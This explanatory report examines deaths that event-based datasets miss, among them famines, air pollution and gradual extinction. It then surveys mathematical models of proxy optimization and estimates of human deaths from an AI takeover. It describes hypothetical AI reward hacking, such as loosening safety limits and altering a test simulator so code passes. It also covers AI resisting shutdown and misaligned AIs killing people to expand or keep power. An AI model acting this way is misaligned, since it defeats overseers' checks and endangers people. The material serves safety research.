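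The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) catalogues wars. The *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines an armed conflict as a fight over government or territory that involves at least one state and causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) defines a single event as a use of armed force by an organised actor that causes at least one direct death at a specific place and date.

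Any threshold produces odd results for cases close to it. PreventionWeb's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis* gives the example of a village of 90 people where lightning kills nine, a tenth of the population, yet EM-DAT might have no record of the deaths. In UCDP's own example, two rebel groups each fight the government and 20 people die in each conflict. Neither counts as an armed conflict, though a single group's fight with 25 deaths would.

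A lower threshold would solve this problem, but it would still miss gradual harm. DesInventar, another disaster database, has effectively no minimum, according to GFDRR's *Disaster records*. Suppose a polluted river kills three people a year in each of 200 villages. After 30 years it will have killed 18,000 people without a single incident that a database could record, however low its threshold.

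For a death to be counted, someone also has to attribute it to the event. EM-DAT counts confirmed deaths and missing people, and its managers acknowledge that it fails to capture deaths from drought, which are mostly indirect. It records just over 20,000 drought deaths in Somalia between 2000 and 2023. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson estimated that the famine of 2010 to 2012 alone killed about 258,000 people in the south and centre of the country.

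Disaster lists also miss many deaths from heat. Our World in Data's *Deaths from natural disasters* notes that deaths from extreme temperatures often go unreported unless researchers model them, and only some countries do. Seven countries, including Japan, France and the United Kingdom, account for about a third of the heat waves that EM-DAT recorded between 2000 and 2024. EM-DAT lists very few in sub-Saharan Africa, probably because nobody reported the heat waves there, so a missing entry may mean only that nobody counted the deaths.

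### Where the famines appear

The disaster database EM-DAT classifies each disaster by the hazard that triggered it, so its staff moved most famines into the drought category and kept "famine" as a secondary label. They put major famines that drought had not mainly caused into a group called "Complex", but in September 2023 they removed all 14 of that group's entries from the main table. A famine that a government causes by seizing grain now has no obvious place in that table.

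Older versions of the disaster database EM-DAT listed the Bengal famine as a drought, with 1.9 million deaths in what is now Bangladesh, although drought probably didn't cause it. For China, they listed a 1959 flood with 2 million deaths, but no natural disaster with a toll close to that of the Chinese famine, which killed about 30 million people.

The war datasets leave out both famines. UCDP's data starts in 1946, after Bengal's famine, and its figures for battle deaths start in 1989. Earlier coverage would not have helped, because Pettersson separates battle-related deaths from deaths by disease and starvation. The Correlates of War project does cover the Second World War, but it counts dead combatants, not Bengal's villagers. The *Political Instability Task Force Atrocities Event Data Collection Codebook* (Schrodt and Ulfelder, 2016) describes a dataset of civilian deaths, but the dataset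 covers only deliberate killing within a wider political conflict, which excludes indifferent harm by definition.

Famine researchers keep a separate catalogue of famines since 1870 that killed at least 100,000 people, described in *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (de Waal, Hatton and Krifcher, 2025). Bengal's famine is far above that threshold, and the World Peace Foundation (2025) lists China's at 36 million deaths. A forecaster who used only EM-DAT and UCDP would miss China's famine, which killed many times more people than all the battles since 1989.

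The famine catalogue also has gaps. De Waal and colleagues set the minimum at 100,000 deaths mainly to keep the work manageable, which excludes famines that devastated small populations. In 1904, German forces in what is now Namibia starved 40,000 to 80,000 Herero and Nama people, more than half the population. A 1953 famine on the Pacific island of Tikopia killed 280 of 1,753 people. The catalogue treats a famine as an episode with an end, so it also leaves out chronic poverty and long-term rises in the death rate. If a country's death rate rose by a fifth and stayed there, the extra deaths would never appear in the catalogue, even if they eventually outnumbered those of a great famine.

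### Deaths from air pollution

The disaster database EM-DAT has only one entry under fog, for the London smog of December 1952, which killed at least 4,000 people and perhaps 12,000. The smog was listed because it was a distinct episode, while ordinary air pollution, which kills far more people, has no entry.

The Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air 2025* estimated that air pollution caused 7.9 million deaths in 2023. The table compares this with deaths in battle (UCDP) and in natural disasters (EM-DAT).

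| Cause | Deaths in 2023 | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | 7.9 million | Modelled excess |
| Battles | about 120,000 | Mostly counts |
| Natural disasters | about 86,000 | Mostly counts |

In 2023, air pollution killed nearly 40 times as many people as the other two causes combined, even though the earthquakes in Turkey and Syria made it a bad year for disasters. Disasters kill 10,000 to 20,000 people in most years, according to Our World in Data's *A century of global deaths from disasters* (2022).

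Nobody counts the victims of air pollution one by one. Researchers follow large groups of people for years and compare death rates in more and less polluted places, allowing for differences such as smoking. This gives a relative risk, $RR$, which is the risk of dying in polluted air divided by the risk in nearly clean air. If everyone in a city breathes the same air, the share of deaths that pollution causes is

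$$\frac{RR - 1}{RR}$$

Suppose 10,000 people in a city die of heart disease each year and pollution raises the risk by 25 percent. Pollution then accounts for $0.25/1.25$, or 20 percent, of these deaths, which is 2,000 a year. Doctors write "heart disease" on all 10,000 death certificates, and no one can tell which 2,000 people would have lived longer in clean air.

Estimates of deaths from air pollution depend on the risk model and on how clean air must be to count as clean. The Health Effects Institute attributes about 5 million of the deaths in its estimate to outdoor fine particles. Jos Lelieveld and colleagues, who used a different risk model, estimated in 2023 that outdoor particles and ozone cause 8.3 million deaths a year. War and disaster counts may be too low because they include only deaths that someone saw and reported. Pollution mostly kills older people through chronic disease,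 whereas earthquakes kill people of all ages, so comparing years of life lost instead of deaths would show a smaller gap.

We can check how much the mismatch in methods matters. In 2008 the Geneva Declaration, a group of governments working on armed violence, suggested four indirect deaths for each direct one as a rough average for wars. De Waal and colleagues warn that this ratio varies widely between studies. If we apply it to both battles and disasters anyway, their combined toll for 2023 is about a million deaths. Even if we also halve the estimate for air pollution, it is almost four times as high. Air pollution therefore probably did kill more people than battles and disasters combined, although the factor of 40 is unreliable.

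Much of this harm comes from indifference. A coal plant, for example, would sell the same electricity if nobody lived downwind. The exceptions include desert dust, which is a natural hazard, and smoke from cooking fires, which accounts for nearly 3 million deaths, mostly among the people who use the fires and their families.

### Recognising a mass extinction

Biologists may have similar trouble recognising a mass extinction. The April 2026 preprint *We might not notice a 'mass' extinction* considers loss rates of 0.004 to 0.053 percent of all species a year, or about 40 to 530 E/MSY. At those rates, losing 75 percent of species, the usual threshold for a mass extinction, would take 2,604 to 34,808 years. The end-Permian extinction, the worst in the fossil record, was also slow, taking an estimated 12,000 to 108,000 years.

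To confirm a gradual loss of species while it was happening, biologists would need to know roughly how many species there are, describe most of them before they vanish, and then show that the missing ones are extinct.

The first step is already difficult, because estimates of the number of animal species range from under 1.8 million to 163 million. Biologists describe about 13,110 new animal species a year, and this figure grows by about 77 each year. If that trend continues and there are 8 million animal species, describing them all would take a little under 300 years, and about 14 percent would go extinct in that time at the highest loss rate. If there are 163 million, it would take almost 1,900 years, and more than 60 percent would go extinct at the same rate.

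Even the loss of a known species is hard to establish. The international standard for declaring a species extinct requires "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died", and *When dates disagree* reports that biologists have wrongly declared more than 100 vertebrate species extinct. Extinctions are counted late partly because biologists are cautious about such mistakes, and partly because of extinction debt, the lag between damage to a habitat and the extinctions it causes.

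The preprint puts the risk of failing to recognise a mass extinction as it unfolds at 49 percent. That figure is the share of tested combinations of assumptions in which the extinction goes unrecognised, not the probability that we would miss a real one. Different assumptions could easily have given 30 or 70 percent. The preprint is more convincing on the simpler point that a small number of recorded extinctions is weak evidence that no mass extinction has begun.

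*Why we might not know if the Earth is experiencing a mass extinction* (Shelton, 2015) describes a proposal by Pincelli Hull and colleagues to watch for species becoming rare instead of waiting for them to die out. Rare animals leave few fossils, so some species that seem to vanish in past mass extinctions may at first have only become scarce. Monitoring could detect such a decline within decades.

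### Structural and slow violence

Social scientists have tried to name the human harm that lists of disasters miss. In 1969 the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung proposed that violence is present whenever people's actual physical and mental condition falls below what it could have been. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis today is violence because treatment exists, but one in the eighteenth century was not, because nobody could have prevented it. Galtung called violence structural if no particular person commits it. Indifferent harm is narrower, because it requires an agent pursuing some goal.

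In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon described destruction that happens gradually and out of sight, such as poisoning by chemicals that remain long after a war. People tend not to see it as violence, and by the time the victims fall ill, reporters and politicians have usually stopped paying attention.

The trouble with counting structural violence is that the total has no natural limit. Gernot Köhler and Norman Alcock attempted a count in 1976, partly by asking how many fewer people would have died if every country had Sweden's life expectancy. They arrived at 14 to 18 million deaths for 1965, depending on the benchmark. In a stable population of $N$ people with life expectancy $L$, about $N/L$ die each year, so the number of excess deaths is

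$$N\left(\frac{1}{L} - \frac{1}{L^*}\right)$$

where $L^*$ is the life expectancy that we think they could have had. For 100 million people who live to 60 on average, this gives about 330,000 deaths a year if the benchmark is 75 years and 490,000 if it is 85. Medical progress raises the benchmark, so structural violence can increase while everyone is living longer. The economist Kenneth Boulding complained in 1977 that Galtung's term covered almost anything he disliked.

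Boulding's objection is a good reason to distrust global totals, but not to leave out gradual deaths. A count becomes much more definite if we specify an agent, a decision and a realistic alternative. For Bengal, we can ask how many more people would have survived if the war cabinet had sent all the grain that India's government requested. Historians will disagree about the number, but they will be estimating the same thing.

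### Single incidents in AI law

Laws on AI also tend to define catastrophe as an event. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the developer's control.

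If AI systems at a thousand companies each caused one death a year, a thousand people would die each year without a catastrophe under this definition. One practical argument for writing the law this way is that a regulator can ask a company to prevent or report a single incident, but no company is responsible for the combined effect of a thousand.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates sudden from gradual loss of control over AI, and includes only the sudden kind among the risks that leading companies typically test for. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists high velocity among the features that help identify a systemic risk, but it also lists harm that is difficult to reverse, which could well be slow.

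The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that this focus on sudden events misses a second kind of AI catastrophe. In a decisive catastrophe, a very capable system causes collapse or extinction in a single event. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, weaken societies until they collapse under a shock they would once have survived. This is plausible, since a drought that causes hardship in one country can cause famine in a more fragile one. But the idea is hard to test, and Boulding's complaint applies to it, because almost any social harm could count as a step towards collapse. The argument would be stronger if someone could identify a level of damage beyond which societies stop recovering.

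*Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025 by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, gives a more specific mechanism. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to keep people reasonably healthy and content. If AI does the work more cheaply, employers who refuse to use it lose business to those who do. A state funded by taxes on AI companies then depends less on its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments do now. Companies can also use their wealth to influence laws and the media, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the change. People could eventually be unable to get even food and land, even if no AI system ever plans to take over.

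China's famine supports part of this argument, since the government's need for farmers eventually limited how many people it starved. A state with machines to grow its grain might have let the famine go on longer.

Critics doubt that people would lose control if AI systems did what their users wanted. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this objection in 2021 to a similar scenario by Andrew Critch. If everyone had a capable and loyal AI adviser, it could warn them early and help them protect their interests. If people still gradually lost power, that would suggest the systems were not really serving them. Pensioners are also a counterexample, since they do little paid work yet have secure incomes and a lot of political influence in many democracies.

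The objection about advisers seems strong for people who already have wealth or votes that count. It is weaker for a worker in a dictatorship, whose adviser might predict a job loss perfectly but be unable to do anything about it. Pensioners keep their influence through elections and property law, and the dispute is partly about whether those would last if governments no longer needed most of their citizens.

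Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the change directly, for example by measuring the share of the economy's income that goes to AI instead of human labour. That share could rise for twenty years without any incident that a developer would have to report.

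## Mathematical models of an optimizer that ignores part of the world

Gambier planters, grain officials and shipowners all pursued measures of success that left something out. Mathematical models can show when pursuing such a measure must harm whatever it omits. These models are heavily simplified, so their results depend on a few strong assumptions.

### Trading away what the reward leaves out

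*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with $L$ attributes that people value. People are better off when any attribute rises, but all the attributes draw on one limited resource, and each has a minimum value. An AI agent changes the world to raise a proxy objective that measures only $J$ of the $L$ attributes.

By their Theorem 1, if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute it ignores is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the agent could lower it slightly and use the shared resource this frees to raise a rewarded attribute. That would increase the reward, so the state would not be final.

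One of their examples is a system that ranks posts for users. The four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100, and the value to people is the sum of the attributes. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the reward is the sum of the first two.

| State | Reward | Value to people |
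|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The agent helps at first, because the rewarded attributes start low and are easy to raise. Along this path, people end up worse off than at the start only after the reward passes 99 percent of its maximum. In the last step, the agent gives up two units of ignored value to gain 0.14 units of reward, because the ignored value does not affect its reward.

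A plain sum lets gains in one attribute make up for losses in another. If the resource limit doubled to 200, the agent would end at (10, 10, 0, 0), worth 20, more than the original 16. But if the third attribute were the number of frogs in a valley, the frogs would be extinct either way.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the result can be arbitrarily bad. It requires that, if there were no floors, the states that the resource allows and that are worth at least a given amount would form a bounded set, whatever that amount is. In other words, moving far enough in any direction would either use too much of the resource or push the world's value below that amount. When the condition holds, an agent with any incomplete reward will end up below whatever value we name, provided that the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough.

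The philosopher Sven Neth gives a simpler example in which this happens. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, considers a world whose value is happiness $x$ plus beauty $y$, with the resource limit

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

Each extra unit of happiness takes twice as many resources as the last. An agent rewarded only for happiness reduces beauty to the minimum allowed. If that minimum is 0, happiness and total value (happiness plus beauty) are both 4.25. If the minimum is −10, happiness reaches only 4.32 and total value falls to about −5.7. Lowering the minimum further can make total value arbitrarily low, because happiness can never rise enough to compensate.

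In another of Neth's examples, the limit is $x + y \le 5$, the value is $x + 2y$ and the agent is rewarded for $y$. Each unit of $x$ it gives up allows one more unit of $y$, which is worth twice as much, so the agent does what people would want however low the floor is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that whether stronger optimization of a proxy does harm depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

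Neth has two objections to Theorem 2. First, real floors may not be low enough. In the happiness example with a floor of 0, an agent that starts at (2, 2), a state worth 4, leaves people slightly better off. Second, the theorem excludes any measure of value with a worst possible level, although a proxy can clearly fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a different condition, which is that some ignored attribute is above its floor today and every possible world in which it hits the floor is worse than today's. When this holds, Theorem 1 guarantees a loss. This condition is easier to apply but stricter than necessary. It fails in the four-attribute example, because the best state with the third attribute at zero is worth about 17.3, more than the starting 16. People still lose in that example because the agent also drives the fourth attribute to zero.

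Theorem 1 matters more than Theorem 2 for the harms in earlier sections. A species' population cannot fall below zero, so its loss has a limit, but at zero the species is extinct.

### Giving the ignored attributes some weight

If the agent in the four-attribute example gave the other attributes a little weight instead of none, it would end up with an amount of each attribute proportional to its weight. In the table, the rewarded attributes have a weight of 1.

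| Weight on each other attribute | Final state | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70) | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | (6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16) | 19.0 |
| 1 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

An optimizer that gives the ignored part of the world half its proper weight recovers most of the lost value, but one that gives it a tenth of that weight still leaves people worse off than at the start. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study AI agents that divide limited effort between qualities that an evaluator measures and those it doesn't. An agent that retains some of its designer's goals tends to put too little effort into the unmeasured qualities but does not always abandon them.

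How much a small weight helps depends on the shape of the resource limit. When the limit is on the sum of the attributes' squares, the first units of an attribute use very little of the resource, so the agent produces some of it even if its weight is tiny. If the limit were on the plain sum of the attributes, the agent would put everything into those with the highest weight, and an attribute with a weight of 0.99 would get nothing if another had a weight of 1.

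*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. For any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, however little people like that state, some objective that rewards every attribute will lead an agent to it or arbitrarily close to it. In the paper's example, a restaurant's AI is rewarded for both meals served and customer satisfaction, but it could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The paper does not show that training is likely to produce such objectives.

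### Accident, indifference and malice

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use a model with no attributes and no shared resource. It has only a set of possible outcomes, each with some value to people. An agent that knows how the world works chooses its actions to get the outcome that its objective ranks highest. They compare it with agents that know less or pursue something else:

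| Agent | What a robot of this kind might do | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without knowledge of the world or of what people value | Fall over and lie there | Accident |
| Skilfully pursues an unrelated goal | Rearrange the world into something useless to people | Indifference |
| Skilfully pursues the opposite of what people value | Seek out the worst outcome it can reach | Malice |

The harm rises from the first row to the last. Malice must be at least as bad as indifference, because an agent that minimizes what people value does at least as badly for them as any other agent in the same world. The gap between accident and indifference rests on an assumption about the world, which Marklund and colleagues defend by arguing that most outcomes are nearly worthless to people and that an ignorant agent isn't competent enough to move the world far from its present state. They call a result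 catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the accident and indifference levels, so an agent can cause a catastrophe without malice.

The second row covers more than indifferent harm, since an agent with an unrelated goal might also target people or use them.

Accidents can be worse than a robot falling over. The *Makambo* ran aground by accident, with disastrous results for Lord Howe Island's birds. But an agent with no knowledge of the world could never have built a steamship or sailed it to the island. The worst accidents probably happen within systems that skilled people have built. For example, an AI system that controls a power grid could do great damage through incompetence.

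### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI that maintains an electricity company's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The company could forbid both tricks after noticing them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

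Their Theorem 1 measures this difficulty in bits of information about what people value. In the simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let $q$ be the share of outcomes that are safe, $p$ the chance that any given outcome turns out to be attainable, and $v$ the chance of a safe result that the designer wants. The objective must then contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{q} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right]$$

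bits. The part in brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor $1/p$ is there because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If only one in a million is attainable, the objective has to identify about a million safe outcomes before the agent can expect to reach one of them.

If one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable and the designer wants a 90 percent chance of safety, the bound is about 8.5 million bits, or roughly a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

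That estimate looks too high, because the part in brackets depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If one outcome in a trillion is safe, picking out a safe one takes about 40 bits. The figure would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost inconceivably rare.

The result also assumes that the value of one outcome can't be used to predict the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption in Theorem 2 by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, so that $p$ becomes the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in a given group. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be attainable together, in which case grouping barely lowers the bound. But if one group contained every future in which people are alive and well, the agent could almost certainly reach one of them, so $p$ would be close to 1 and the bound would drop from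 8.5 million bits to about 8.5. However, a group that broad might include futures in which healthy people live in prison. The strength of the theorem therefore depends on how well an AI can generalize about what people value, which they mostly leave to future work.

An objective that is right almost everywhere can still fail if it is badly wrong in one place. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. An AI that agrees with people about the other three settings but gives the crash the highest score will choose it. A junction with 20 switches would have more than a million settings to check. By contrast, if an objective were never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ in any state, maximizing it would lead to an outcome at most $2\varepsilon$ worse for people than the best one available.

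### Limiting or updating the objective

Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with limited capability can do better than one that acts without knowledge, even if its objective contains very little information. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Their limited agent chooses a mix of plans, $P$, that maximizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\text{reward}] - D(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

where $P_0$ is a mix chosen without knowledge, $D$ measures how far $P$ departs from it, and $\lambda$ is the optimization pressure. The agent then picks each plan with a probability proportional to its probability in $P_0$ times $e^{\lambda \times \text{reward}}$.

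Suppose there are 1,000 plans, all equally likely at first. Of these, 100 help people, each worth 1 to them and earning a reward of 1. Another 899 change little, each worth 0.5 and earning no reward. The last plan is a cheat that earns a reward of 2 but is worth 0 to people.

| Pressure $\lambda$ | Chance of the cheating plan | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 0.70 |
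| 5 | 58% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 99.5% | 0.005 |

Moderate pressure gives the best average value, but it also makes the cheating plan about 32 times as likely as with no pressure, so a higher average does not necessarily mean a lower risk of catastrophe. The theorem shows that a suitable objective and pressure exist, but not how to find them. Developers limit the pressure by keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself or by stopping training early. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as quantilizers, which pick at random from, say, the best tenth of the available actions.

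People can also change the objective as the world changes. In the four-attribute example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method rewards the attributes that add the most value per unit of resource. At (1, 1, 7, 7), these are the first two. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four add the same value per unit, so people should stop the agent. This method works only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The agent must also be efficient, meaning it never destroys an ignored attribute for no gain.

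A simpler rule would forbid the agent from changing the ignored attributes at all. Every gain in reward would then be a gain for people. But at (1, 1, 7, 7) the ignored attributes already use 98 of the 100 units of resource, so an agent following this rule could not improve anything.

Neth objects that updating the reward in this way requires people to measure every attribute and how much it matters, when they used a proxy because they couldn't do that. A less demanding rule is to stop the agent when things start getting worse, but the damage may appear late, as it does with extinction debt. The rule also fails if an AI system resists being switched off.

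### Testing the assumptions on farms and AI systems

Both models are about AI, but their mathematics does not require the optimizer to be a machine. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* describes similar failures of proxies in governments, social systems and evolution.

| Assumption | Land use | Trained AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Values of different outcomes are independent | No | No |
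| The objective never changes | Often true for decades | True of a released model, but not of its successors |
| The agent optimizes fully | Rarely | Rarely so far |
| Everything competes for one resource | Mostly | Weakly for text, more strongly for physical work |

Independence is the least realistic assumption. A valley that loses one hectare of forest usually keeps almost all its value, and trained AI systems can apply what they learn from one example to similar ones. This weakens Marklund's information bound but does not affect Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems, which do not assume independence.

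Objectives in land use can stay much the same for a long time. Singapore's forest reserves were a kind of update to the objective, but the colonial government later reversed it. AI developers change their training objectives often, but once a company releases a model, its parameters are usually fixed. Marklund and colleagues note that such a model is not explicitly maximizing anything, but leave open whether it might behave as if it were.

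Farmers rarely optimize fully and often settle for a good enough harvest. People leave enough of the world's plant growth to keep most ignored species well above the minimum they need to survive, although Singapore came much closer to that minimum. AI developers also stop well short of full optimization, but the pressure to go further could increase as systems become more capable.

The assumption that goals compete for one resource is realistic for habitat loss, since a hectare of maize can't also be a forest. Higher yields reduce this competition but don't end it. The assumption fails for the rats on Lord Howe Island and for the chytrid fungus, because the deaths of the birds and frogs freed no resource that the shipowner or the frog trader could use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model therefore leaves out a large part of the indifferent harm that people have done.

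When an AI system writes text, the qualities of that text compete only weakly with each other, and Wang and Huang note that extra reasoning can improve both accuracy and coherence. The model would fit much better if AI systems ran mines, farms and power stations, because these compete with people for land, water and energy.

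## Whether a misaligned AI would kill people as a side effect

An optimizer that gives something no weight may deplete it completely, but in some of the models even a modest weight preserves most of it. If misaligned AI systems took over and held effectively all power on Earth, people's survival could therefore depend on whether those systems gave it any weight, and on how much they would have to give up to spare people.

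In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would have about a 25 percent chance of killing everyone. He also guesses that it would kill about half of the people then alive on average, weighting each possible outcome by its likelihood. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, but he breaks the estimate down by cause, so a reader who disagrees can see which number to change.

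### Three causes of death

Greenblatt estimates that industrial expansion would be the largest cause of death. AIs with full control might build factories and power plants so fast that they boiled the oceans. They might also kill people to win or keep power, or because they wanted people dead.

| Cause | Kind of harm | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | Mostly indifferent | 30% of people in expectation | 15% |
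| Killing to win or keep power | Targeted, to remove an obstacle | 25% of people in expectation | 5% |
| Wanting people dead | Mostly targeted, for its own sake | 8% chance that many die | 4% |

The figures for killing to win or keep power apply only if expansion doesn't cause extinction, so killing for power adds a little over 4 percentage points to the extinction risk. Together the causes come to about 23 percent, close to his overall estimate of 25 percent, and expansion accounts for almost two thirds of the risk. In the other 75 percent of outcomes he expects about 35 percent of people to die, so the expected share of people killed across all outcomes is $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$.

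Some of the deaths that Greenblatt attributes to expansion would not be indifferent harm, because he includes people whom AIs use for energy and materials or kill for being mildly in the way. He gives no separate figures for these deaths.

A weak AI would have more reason than a strong one to kill for power, because it would be less sure of winning without killing. A failed attempt to take power could also kill many people, for example if a rogue AI started a pandemic. But an AI that still needed human allies might avoid killing.

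Greenblatt thinks AIs are unlikely to want people dead for its own sake. But people appear constantly in AIs' training, so AIs could end up with strange preferences about them. He counts it as death if an AI changes people against their will so much that they effectively become someone else. He also mentions that an AI might threaten to harm people as a means of extorting something from a third party that cares about them.

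### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt expects that keeping people alive would delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AIs would eventually have the resources of a huge number of other stars, so he estimates that the delay would lose them well under a billionth of the total. If one ten-billionth of those resources were lost each year as distant galaxies drifted out of reach, a month's delay would lose about one part in 120 billion.

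If sparing people is this cheap, an AI that cared about them only very slightly might do it. Greenblatt gives an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive. They might care a little themselves, or expect someone else who cares to reward them, such as an alien civilisation they meet later. He then allows about a 15 percent chance that the motive wouldn't be enough. The chance that people survive the expansion is

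$$0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 0.72$$

which leaves a 28 percent chance that a large share of people die. He lowers this to 25 percent, partly because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. An AI that only wanted to master the game of Go might do people no more harm than people do to most plankton.

The result depends heavily on the chance that the AI has a slight motive to spare people. One reader put this chance at 10 to 15 percent at most. Using 12 percent raises the chance that expansion kills a large share of people from 28 to about 90 percent. The reader's main reason was that an AI probably wouldn't have taken over if its developers had managed to make it care about people in a lasting way. This is a fair point, since the AIs that take over would be ones whose training had gone wrong. But training could fail to make an AI obedient and still leave it with some reluctance to kill.

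A billionth of the AIs' resources could also be a very large amount. The same reader imagined an AI that values a human life as much as a thousandth of a star, and thought it would accept a short delay to spare people. To that AI, eight billion people are worth eight million stars. But if it could eventually reach $10^{20}$ stars, a delay that lost it one part in 100 billion of them would lose it a billion stars, so it would let people die. An AI that wanted to devote a fixed share of its resources to people, even a millionth, would spare them easily. So whether an AI would spare people depends on the form its concern for them takes, as well as on the share of its resources that sparing them would use.

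### Soares and Christiano on slight concern

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes how an AI that is truly indifferent to people might kill them. It might burn the living world for energy, or surround the sun with solar collectors, which would freeze the Earth. It might do both, because any source that yields more energy than it takes to collect is worth using. It would also have a reason to kill people deliberately, since they could build another superintelligence that might compete with it.

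Of these deaths, only the ones on the frozen Earth would be side effects, so even an AI that was indifferent to people might not kill them mainly in that way.

Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like them. He thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

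Paul Christiano replied in a comment. He thought an AI takeover had about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, and that Soares had not explained why the chance should be even that high. He estimated that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and honouring gods they don't believe in. He knew of no plausible model of an AI's psychology that would make us confident it cared about people less than that.

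Christiano thought an AI might kill people incidentally because it didn't care about them at all, but he thought three other causes were more likely. The most likely was a conflict between powerful AIs, in which each has to expand quickly or seize resources from people to win. The other two were that weak AIs might kill people during a takeover, and that an AI might have preferences that conflict with human survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth into a data centre.

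Christiano seems to disagree with Greenblatt about whether side effects would be the main cause, but much of the disagreement comes from how they classify cases. Suppose an AI racing to outbuild a rival ruins the climate and kills people as a side effect. It might have spared them in peacetime. This report still counts their deaths as indifferent harm, even though the AI cares about people a little, because it would have built just as fast on an empty planet.

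In reply, Soares said he had only meant to describe an AI that doesn't care at all. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something rather like people, but expected it to make an improved version of that thing and let the originals die. This seems a good objection if the AI merely likes human-like things. It is much weaker if training leaves the AI reluctant to kill, because replacing people would require killing them.

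Another commenter replied to Soares's point about rivals that, once AIs controlled everything, guarding each person with several superintelligences would take far less than a trillionth of the AIs' resources. Such guards would remove the need to kill people after a takeover, but not during one.

In 2024 Yudkowsky responded to the argument that an AI could easily leave the Earth its sunlight. The Earth, with radius $R$ and distance $d$ from the sun, intercepts a share of the sun's output equal to

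$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

For someone with 170 billion dollars, the same share is 77 dollars. Yudkowsky pointed out that a billionaire won't give a stranger 77 dollars just because it is a small part of his fortune.

Christiano would agree that an AI needs some motive as well as the means. Very rich people give away much more than 77 dollars, but they choose from millions of recipients, and any particular stranger usually gets nothing. The comparison is therefore strongest if people would be one of countless things an AI could help with the same resources, while Christiano's view is more plausible if AIs would single out the civilisation that made them for help. Neither of them has good evidence about this, so we should distrust both the claim that extinction is near-certain and confidence that an AI would spare us.

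### When a slight motive fails

Greenblatt lists several ways people could die even if the AIs had a slight motive to spare them, including the AIs' impatience. If an AI values everything 5 percent less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces the value of what it wants by about 0.4 percent, which is four million times a billionth. But an impatient AI also has less to gain from a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal with people.

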